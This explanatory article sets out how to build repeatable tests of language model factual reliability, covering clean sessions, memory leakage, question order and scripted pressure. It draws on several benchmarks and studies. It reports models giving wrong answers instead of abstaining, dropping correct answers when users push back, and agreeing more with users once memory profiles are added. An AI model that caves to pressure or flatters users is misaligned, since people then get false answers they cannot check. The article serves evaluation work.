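# Designing a repeatable test of language model factual reliability: session isolation, question order and escalating pressure

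## What a factual reliability test measures

A factual reliability test measures how often a language model gives correct answers to questions whose answers are already known. Buyers use such tests to choose between models, and developers use them to check whether a new version has improved. The score depends on the conversation as well as the model, because a model may give the right year for a treaty in a new chat and the wrong year ten turns later, after the user has argued with it.

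A tester might put twenty questions to one chatbot in a single chat. The first few are easy, such as what the capital of Australia is. By question ten they are obscure, and from question fifteen the tester turns hostile, disputing answers and telling the chatbot it has been wrong all along. The chatbot gets fourteen right, and the tester reports a score of 70%.

Nobody can interpret that 70%, because difficulty, position, tone and accumulated history all changed together. Suppose five of the six errors fall among the last six questions. Those questions were the hardest, so perhaps the model lacked the facts. But they also came last and in the harshest tone, and the chat already contained the sixth error, which may have led to others. No analysis of the twenty answers can separate these effects, because the tester never asked a hard question early and politely, or an easy one late and rudely.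 A second tester who asked the same questions more politely might report 85%, and nobody could tell from the two transcripts why the scores differ.

### What the model receives at each turn

History belongs on that list because the model keeps no memory of the chat between messages, so the chat software resends the whole conversation each time. The model receives one long text containing the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the user normally does not see), then all the earlier messages and replies in order, and finally the new message. When the tester asks question 15, the model also receives the previous fourteen questions and their replies. These earlier turns are the history, and they can change the answer. If reply 9 contained an error, that error is part of the input for question 15.

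A model can process only a limited amount of text in one request, including the conversation so far. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for that OpenAI model. Twenty short questions fall far below that limit, but a very long session can reach it, and the software must then shorten something. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, used to condense earlier work into summaries, each of which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Codex can now keep notes and search the older text instead. In a very long session, the text the model receives may therefore differ from what the user can scroll back to.

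Each reply also depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. If the right year has a 70% probability and a wrong one has 30%, asking the identical question in ten new chats will yield about seven right answers and three wrong ones. Some systems let the tester reduce the randomness, usually through a setting called temperature, but a single correct reply is still weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

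### Three outcomes and two quantities

A reply to a factual question is correct if it matches the reference answer, wrong if it gives a different one, and an abstention if the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Abstentions need their own category because the harm they do is different from that of a wrong answer, in that the user knows to look elsewhere.

A protocol has to measure two quantities from these outcomes and keep them separate. Baseline accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a clean session with no pressure. Stability under pressure is the share of those correct answers that stay correct after the tester applies a fixed pressure, such as a message that disputes the answer and asserts a false one. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

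| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, each in a new session | 100 | 100 |
| Correct | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 8 | 8 |
| **Baseline accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Still correct after one pushback | 76 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| **Stability under pressure** | **95%** | **60%** |

The two models are equally reliable for a user who reads the first answer and leaves, but B is much worse for one who argues, and a ranking by baseline accuracy would not show this. A test that recorded only the final answers could not distinguish B, which ends with 48 of its correct answers intact, from a third model that got only 48 right at first and never changed an answer. The third model lacks facts that B gives at first and then abandons, and the two faults presumably need different repairs.

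The denominator of stability includes only answers that were correct at first, since a model should get no credit for repeating an error. Because of sampling, a few of the 32 answers that B lost would have changed even if the tester had simply asked again. Isolating the effect of the pushback therefore requires a comparison run with a neutral message in its place.

### AA-Omniscience, a single-question measure

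AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and abstention with some care, but not stability under pressure. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short, exact answer. The model has no tools or background material. Its system prompt instructs it to give just the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

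A second model then grades the reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a table, the reply counts as not attempted. A reply that the model does not know the answer, followed by two candidates, also counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

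Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues then define:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Under the second formula, a hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and abstained or answered partially on the rest. It does not mean that half of all its answers were wrong. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) shared the top accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 answered about 39 wrong and GPT-5 about 49.

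Those models are now old. The current version of the benchmark, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The most recent rates for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). "Effort" in the table is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

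| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |

Hallucination rates vary widely and do not follow accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about five in every 100 questions overall. At the start of November, the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%. Its net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones per 100 questions, was 46, implying about 22 wrong answers and a hallucination rate of roughly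 70%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave ten more right answers than Carbon and about seventeen more wrong ones. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is probably the better choice for anyone who cannot check.

A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth of the 36 models in their original ranking.

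Other researchers define hallucination rate and accuracy differently, so a rate means little without its formula. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another benchmark of model knowledge, reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference descriptions in 38.8% of responses, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Under the Artificial Analysis formula, the same responses would give hallucination rates of about 49% and 96%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as accurate, and in one of its tests abstention is the right response to all 100 items. A model that declined to answer every question would have an accuracy of 100% on that test and 0% on AA-Omniscience.

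None of these figures measures what happens when a user disputes the answer, and adding turns to the conversation is not enough to measure it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, uses three-turn conversations in which a separate model writes two follow-up questions. To measure stability, a tester needs to ask the same question with and without pressure and compare the two answers. AA-Symmetry, a test from Artificial Analysis, is closer to that design. It checks whether a model's decision holds when the tester reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. This measures stability against changes of wording, so a model could pass it and still give way to an insistent user.

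### What "repeatable" requires

A test is repeatable if another tester, working from the same materials, gets the same result within a stated margin. The second tester needs the questions, the reference answers, the system prompt, the exact model version with its effort and sampling settings, the grading rules, and the full text and order of every message. Hostile remarks therefore have to be written in advance, because nobody else can repeat a conversation in which the tester improvised them in response to the model's replies.

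AA-Omniscience meets most of these conditions. Jackson and colleagues printed the system prompt and grading instructions in full and named the grading model. They released only a tenth of the questions, to keep developers from training on the whole set, so outsiders cannot repeat the complete test. The public questions seem to be a good substitute for the full set when only an overall score is needed. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, and an average difference of 0.2 points.

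The versions of the question set and the model matter as much as wording. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, compared with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But in October Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the question set, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and revising faulty ones. Some of the difference may come from these changes, so the two rates alone don't establish that OpenAI's models now guess much less. The models change quickly as well. Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If a score is reported without a model version and a date, readers soon can't tell which model it describes,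 so they can't repeat the test.

The margin depends on how many questions the tester asks and how many times they are repeated. Jackson and colleagues repeated their 6,000-question test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must refer to the scale from −1 to 1, since a single changed answer would move the 100-point score by more than 0.005. On the 100-point scale the spread is under half a point, which they considered small enough to justify running each model only once. With twenty questions, one changed answer moves the accuracy score by five points.

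A test can be repeatable without producing an interpretable score. The tester from the beginning could save all twenty messages as a script, fix the model version and settings, run the script fifty times and publish the average with its margin of error. Others could then reproduce the result. But in every run, the later questions would still be harder, asked more forcefully and preceded by a longer conversation, so the average would not separate the questions the model could never answer from those on which it gave in to pressure.

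## How earlier turns change a later answer

Asking several questions in one session can change a model's answers even if the tester never argues with it, because each reply becomes part of the conversation history. An answer to one question can influence the answer to a related one, and an error in an early reply can reappear later. A model that answers before it has all the information may also fail to revise its answer when the rest arrives.

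### How one answer shifts the next

Carry-over is the effect of one question or its answer on the answer to a later, different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured it in 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model was tested with six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Counting both orders, the six questions form 30 pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

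For each pair, Armstrong asked the first question, filled in an answer as if the model had given it, and then asked the second question. Armstrong ran every pair twice, once with Yes filled in and once with No. The two conversations differed only in that single token, so any difference in the second answer must come from the first answer. Neither conversation contained an instruction to be consistent.

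Armstrong expressed the second answer in log-odds, written ℓ:

ℓ = ln( P(Yes) / P(No) )

This is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. The coupling of a pair is then:

coupling = ℓ(second question, after a first Yes) − ℓ(second question, after a first No)

Suppose a model is asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. In this invented example, the probability that it answers Yes to the second question is 40% after a first Yes and 20% after a first No. The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is 0.98. A positive coupling means that a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No. If the second question were whether chess is mainly a hobby, the coupling might well be negative, because a first Yes could make a second Yes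 less likely.

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by 71 points, and a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in every pair. That model seems to have mostly repeated its previous word.

Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, but it often works against consistency. In 15 of the 22 models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings are sensible, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But the share of positive pairs ranged from 12% to 100% across models that answered the same questions, so the logic of the questions can't fully explain the negative couplings.

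The same shift in log-odds from earlier turns changes the probability of an answer most when the model is unsure. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 50% down to 27%, but takes 99% down only to 97%. If facts behave like these judgments, the model's answer about the capital of Australia should stay the same after almost any harmless history, while its answer about a date it is less sure of might change.

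Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. A model represents the preceding text as long lists of numbers, which differ depending on whether the first answer was Yes or No. Averaging this difference over many questions gives one direction in the model's internal space. Armstrong then replaced the component along that direction with its average value in ordinary text, which left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75% of it in the 19 models trained to follow instructions. The same direction works for questions about chess, tomatoes and lawyers, so the first answer seems to leave a general trace of Yes or No, and the next question largely determines which way that trace shifts the next answer.

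The system prompt can also change how an earlier answer affects a later one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had positive couplings in 12% of pairs when the prompt told it to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. The internal components that passed the first answer on to the second had opposite effects under the two prompts. Armstrong found no such reversal in five other models, but a tester who changes the system prompt between runs can't assume that carry-over stays the same.

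Deleting the direction is impractical for testing because it requires access to the model's internals, and in Qwen3-4B it also reversed about a third of the answers to questions asked alone. Armstrong's results are limited as evidence about factual tests because the first answers were inserted, the models could not reason before answering, and many of the questions, such as whether a penguin is cute, have no correct answer.

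### Errors that reappear

When an earlier answer is wrong, the model may build on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. On a long task made of simple steps, which combined looking up numbers with keeping a running total, errors in a model's history led to further errors. Limiting the history to the most recent turns improved performance. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

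*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes that work, covering Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that larger models were just as susceptible to self-conditioning. But the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. This null result is important for current tests because the leading models now usually reason before they reply.

A stronger model still repeats some errors in ordinary conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 real conversations. A second model flagged 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) for "context pollution", in which material from an earlier reply wrongly shapes a later one. The most common fault was sticking to an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed it. In 27 replies (3.7% of the total), GPT-5.2 repeated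 a false claim from an earlier reply or treated it as true.

Huang and colleagues tested whether long histories were confusing the model by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generating new answers. They did this for the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories, and none of the new answers showed the pollution. Length alone therefore does not explain the errors. The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, though, because unrelated text contains no false fact for the model to repeat.

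Earlier replies can also help. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare answers written with the full history and with parts of it removed. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full text. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially, since many requests refer to earlier turns. But 36.4% of the user's messages made sense alone. Every question in a factual test should too, so that the tester can remove the history without removing anything the model needs.

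### Answering too early

The best-known evidence that conversation lowers accuracy comes from tasks that users reveal bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five because eight snowballs melt each hour.

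All 15 models did worse when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages, with an average drop of 39% across six kinds of task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on the maths problems. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instructions accounted for little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate ability from luck. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the gradual conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even when the temperature was set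 to zero for both the model and the simulated user.

The transcripts suggest why. The models tended to offer full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on those attempts after the user had supplied the real details. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, the user restated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given the same list in a new conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation presumably caused most of the remaining 14-point gap.

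Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested more directly what happens when a model sees its own replies. The experiments used three context policies, which are rules for what the model receives at each turn:

- **Full history:** all the earlier user messages and model replies, followed by the new message.
- **User turns only:** the user's messages so far, without the model's replies.
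- **Verified summary:** a correct statement of where the task stands, computed by a separate program, followed by the new message.

The first study compared keeping the full conversation history with keeping only the user turns, on 48 of the split maths problems from Laban and colleagues. The table shows how many problems each model had solved by the last turn.

| Model | User turns only | Full history | Adjusted *p* |
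|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 48 (0.896) | 33 of 48 (0.688) | 0.026 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 46 of 48 (0.958) | 41 of 48 (0.854) | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 48 (0.354) | 3 of 48 (0.063) | 0.004 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect, adjusted for testing three models. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B are significant and the result for Llama-4 Scout is not. This is weak evidence that Llama-4 Scout is unaffected by the replies, because the two policies gave different outcomes on only seven of its problems, and the user-turns-only policy did better on six of those.

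Each reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information. With its earlier replies in context, Mistral-7B tended to fail by repeating that statement at the last turn, even though it had all the information by then. A model can apparently keep repeating a non-answer as well as a wrong answer.

Şenol's second study used 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project schedules. Each turn described new events, such as a delivery, and included a question about the result. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B all fell from about 60% accuracy in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In the conversations where questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the verified summary.

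The comparison doesn't show that the models' own replies caused the collapse, because the summary also shortened the input and did the bookkeeping for the model, and Şenol did not run this study with user turns only. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same message became more alike in wording. A tester who asks again in a conversation where accuracy has already fallen may therefore just get the same mistake in almost the same words.

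Both of Şenol's studies tested older models on arithmetic and state tracking. Neither tested factual recall, where each question is complete in itself and its answer does not depend on a running total.

### Results on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy over several turns, but the loss depends heavily on how the user changes the request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of grade-school maths problems when each came in one message. Accuracy was 96% when the user supplied two details later, and 97% when the user corrected two details. It fell to 87.5% when the user twice switched from one task to a related one, and to 80.5% when the conversation combined all three kinds of change.

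Some models lost almost nothing on software repair, even with all six changes. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% with and without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 86% to 84%, or one task out of 50. Three other models fell to zero. One of them, GPT-5.1, often hit its limit on tool calls, so its score is a poor measure of how earlier turns affect an answer.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. Across eight models, splitting a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points. The table gives results for two of the newer models.

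| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost only three points on code but more than half its accuracy on database queries. Its 18-point loss on maths is much larger than GPT-5.5's three-point loss when the user supplied details later. This difference may partly be because Tack and colleagues held back only two details, while Chen and colleagues split the whole problem and revealed one piece per message.

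Average accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points when the simulated user asked two clarifying questions that didn't change the task. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the plain multi-turn version. The rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the new errors, so a statement can affect the answer even after the user has withdrawn it.

A replay experiment suggests that the models' own replies cause only a small part of these losses. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 completed conversations in which five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, had received a task in pieces. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered roughly a seventh of the average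 loss of about 0.19 from splitting the tasks.

That small average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tool calls but lowered them by 0.133 on code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. Among tasks scored simply as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably have happened if the tasks had been rerun with the replies left in. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

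Those single-reply edits also show that most earlier replies do no harm. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with a single message, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. On average, 58% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 32% improved the result and 11% made it worse. Whether a reply mattered had almost nothing to do with how recent it was, so a tester can't make a long chat safe by discarding only the latest exchanges.

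Training can reduce the losses. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task revealed gradually as they would to the same task given in one message. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. A new version of a model may therefore handle earlier turns very differently from the last one, even if its factual knowledge is the same.

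Most of these experiments, except for Armstrong's yes/no judgments, required the model to combine information from several turns, which a factual quiz does not. Laban and colleagues call conversations "episodic" if each turn can be judged alone, and they found that models do better in them than in conversations that reveal a task gradually. Testers should therefore not expect a list of separate factual questions to produce losses of 20 or 40 points. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical benchmarks, which are closer to factual questions, but its conversations included incorrect suggestions, a form of pressure.

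GPT-5.2 carried over a false fact in 3.7% of its replies, which is probably the most relevant figure. At that rate, a twenty-question chat would contain fewer than one such reply on average, but in a test that short, even one changed answer could reverse the ranking of two similar models. The rate is probably lower for unrelated questions and higher for several questions about the same person or event.

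## Starting each test from a clean session

Asking each question in a new session is the simplest way to stop one answer from affecting the next. But a new chat in a consumer app is often not empty, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all add information from the user's earlier chats. In a clean session, the model receives only the tester's question and instructions, plus any system prompt that the provider always adds.

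### What can leak into a new chat

| Route | What it can add | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Details that the app kept from earlier chats | Turn memory off before the first message |
| Past chats | Summaries of old conversations, or passages found by searching them | Turn off references to past chats |
| Custom instructions | Standing requests about style or content | Clear them |
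| Account and location | The user's name, city or exact position | Use a separate test account, refuse precise location, and record the rest |
| Files and connected apps | Uploaded documents, project notes, email | Work outside projects, empty the file library and disconnect the apps |
| Web search | Pages that change from day to day | Turn search off, or save the queries and pages |
| Conversation identifiers | Earlier messages held on the provider's servers | Send no identifier with the request |

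Information removed from one source may still be available through another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT made from it, and deletions can take time to take effect. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, so two testers who ask the same question with search on may get answers based on different pages.

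Memory can carry information between questions within a single test. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for personal plans, and Claude saves topics during a chat rather than after it ends. A tester who asks each of twenty questions in an ordinary new chat, and disputes some of the answers, may therefore be running something closer to one long session. An older version of the feature, which a few organisations still have, updates its summary every 24 hours, so information from earlier chats might not affect answers until the second day of testing.

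Projects group chats and files on one subject. If the user has memory turned on, Claude can use what it saved in a project in chats outside that project. Users can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before the first message. Claude then can't search past chats from that chat, although searches from later chats can still find that chat.

Gemini uses past chats by default. A feature called Personal Intelligence can add information from connected Google apps. Users can turn it off for one chat, but it comes back on in every new chat, so a tester has to switch it off each time. Switching it off also doesn't stop the current chat from influencing later ones.

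### What temporary and incognito chats exclude

All three apps have a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. This protects later sessions from the current one, but a test also needs protection from earlier sessions, and the modes differ in how they handle this. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*.

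| Mode | What it leaves out | What the app may still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Limited context from earlier chats, for safety in rare high-risk situations |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Personalized" | None of these, though it creates no new memories | Memory, custom instructions, plugins |
| Claude incognito chat | Existing memory | Custom styles and personal preferences |
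| Gemini temporary chat | Personalised responses, connected apps, and Gems (custom versions of Gemini) | The user's general location, or precise location with permission |

A ChatGPT tester therefore needs the unpersonalized option, and a Claude tester has to clear the preferences by hand. Turning off Claude's search of past chats in the settings is also sensible, because Anthropic explicitly rules out such searches for chats with memory off but not for incognito chats. In the new version of the Claude app, incognito chats also can't run code or create files, which shouldn't matter for a question about a treaty but might for one that needs a calculation.

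Using Gemini without signing in also excludes past chats and personalised responses. But only signed-in users can choose the model, so a signed-out tester can't hold it constant. A new account with no history is probably better.

Testers should check these settings on the day of the test, since providers change them. An older OpenAI help page for the Mac app still describes a temporary chat as a blank slate that uses no memories but follows custom instructions. Now one kind of temporary chat uses both memories and custom instructions, and the other uses neither. The technology site Notebookcheck found the new menu in a free German account on 29 August 2026, although OpenAI's release notes listed only paid plans. Two people following the same written instructions in the same week could easily have had different settings, so testers should save a screenshot of the settings with the results.

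### The programming interface

An application programming interface (API) lets a tester's program send requests to a model without going through the consumer app. OpenAI describes each text request as independent and stateless, meaning that the server adds nothing from earlier requests unless the tester passes the identifier of a stored conversation or of the previous response. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default. Storage alone does not add old responses to new requests, but turning it off is an easy precaution.

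Claude's API is also stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Message threads, a beta feature, keep the conversation on the server, so later requests contain only the new messages. A tester who wants clean sessions should not use this feature.

With both interfaces, the most likely cause of a leak is probably a mistake in the tester's own program, such as adding each question to a list of messages and never emptying the list. The tester can detect this from the number of input tokens. In Anthropic's examples, a request with only a short greeting uses 12 input tokens, while one with that greeting, a reply and a further question uses 30. OpenAI bills all earlier input in a linked chain of responses as new input, so a hidden history should raise the count there too. If the question, system prompt and settings are the same, the count should be the same in every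 run.

The API makes isolation easier, but an API test measures something slightly different because it leaves out the app's memory and usual instructions, and includes web search only if the tester provides it. Someone comparing models should normally use the API. A company deciding whether its staff can rely on ChatGPT should also test the app with the settings its staff will have, although it can't see everything the model receives there.

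### A leak check

A tester can check for leaks by stating a harmless invented fact in one session and asking for it in another. The fact should be impossible to guess and sound worth remembering. Memory features select details about the user, so "My rowing boat is called Tamarisk Forty-One" is a better choice than a made-up population figure, which might not be saved even when memory is working.

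1. Mention the boat's name in an ordinary chat with memory on.
2. Open a new session with exactly the settings planned for the test, and ask what the boat is called. Ask again in another such session a day later.
3. Ask in an ordinary new chat with memory on, where the name ought to come back.
4. Ask in an account that has never received the name.

If the name comes back in step 2, information has leaked into the session, and the tester can block one possible route at a time until the name stops appearing. Putting a different invented fact in the custom instructions, a project file and a past chat would identify the route immediately. Step 4 guards against a name that the model could guess. The check adds material to the account, so the tester should use new facts each time and afterwards delete both the chats and any memories made from them.

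A negative result is weaker evidence. If the name doesn't appear in step 3 either, the check can't detect leaks, so the name's absence in step 2 isn't evidence of a clean session. Even if the name does appear in step 3, step 2 shows only that this fact didn't appear in reply to this question at this time. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail or search the history for every reply. Its memory summary and the list of sources under a reply may both be incomplete, so an empty list doesn't prove that a session was clean.

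The number of attempts also limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose they plant 20 different facts and none comes back. If each fact had the same independent chance *p* of leaking, the probability of no leaks would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can rule out only leak rates above about 14%. Asking 20 times about one fact would show even less, since the app either saved that fact or didn't.

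The check also does not detect information that changes an answer without appearing in it. For example, a model might receive a note that the user is a confident amateur historian, never mention it, and agree more readily with the user's dates. The tester can look for this effect by asking the same questions several times in both the test account and a new, empty one, then comparing the accuracy.

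### How much memory changes the answers

The evidence that memory makes models more agreeable is strongest for personal advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students averaged 90 queries each, or about 34,000 tokens per person with the replies. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original poster to be at fault. Each description ended with a question such as whether the user had been wrong.

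Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile, a short description of the student extracted from that conversation. Another model, GPT-4o, marked each reply as agreeing with the user if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The last two columns below show the change from the no-context result, in percentage points.

| Model | Agreement with no context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
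|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the figures combine the effects of the information and the instruction. Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves because the APIs don't include the commercial memory features, which may work differently.

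Agreement rose even without information about the user. When the researchers replaced a student's conversation with unrelated exchanges of the same length, agreement increased by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Even if an account has been used only for harmless test questions, its history could therefore affect later answers if it carries over into new sessions.

None of this measured factual accuracy. There is no reference answer for whether someone was wrong to seem unenthusiastic about a friend's news, and a model that flatters the user on that question may still give the right date for a treaty.

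The closest test that used factual questions suggests a much smaller effect. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree. For each, a model wrote a plausible misconception, and two models then simulated a short conversation in which a user expressed it. The model under test answered the question with no context, after the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from the conversation.

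Their measure of sycophancy is close to one minus stability under pressure. It is the share of questions answered correctly with no context on which the model switched to the specific wrong option that the misconception supported. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Condition | Science and medicine: accuracy | Science and medicine: sycophancy | Moral dilemmas: accuracy | Moral dilemmas: sycophancy |
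|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

The 1.3% in the first row is the rate at which answers switched with no misconception present, so it reflects chance. Subtracting it leaves an effect of about 1 to 2.5 percentage points on science and medicine, compared with 17 to 40 on the moral dilemmas. Leaked memories may therefore have little effect, on average, on a strong model's answers to factual questions. But this test used only one misconception per question, and months of arguments in an account's history might have a larger effect.

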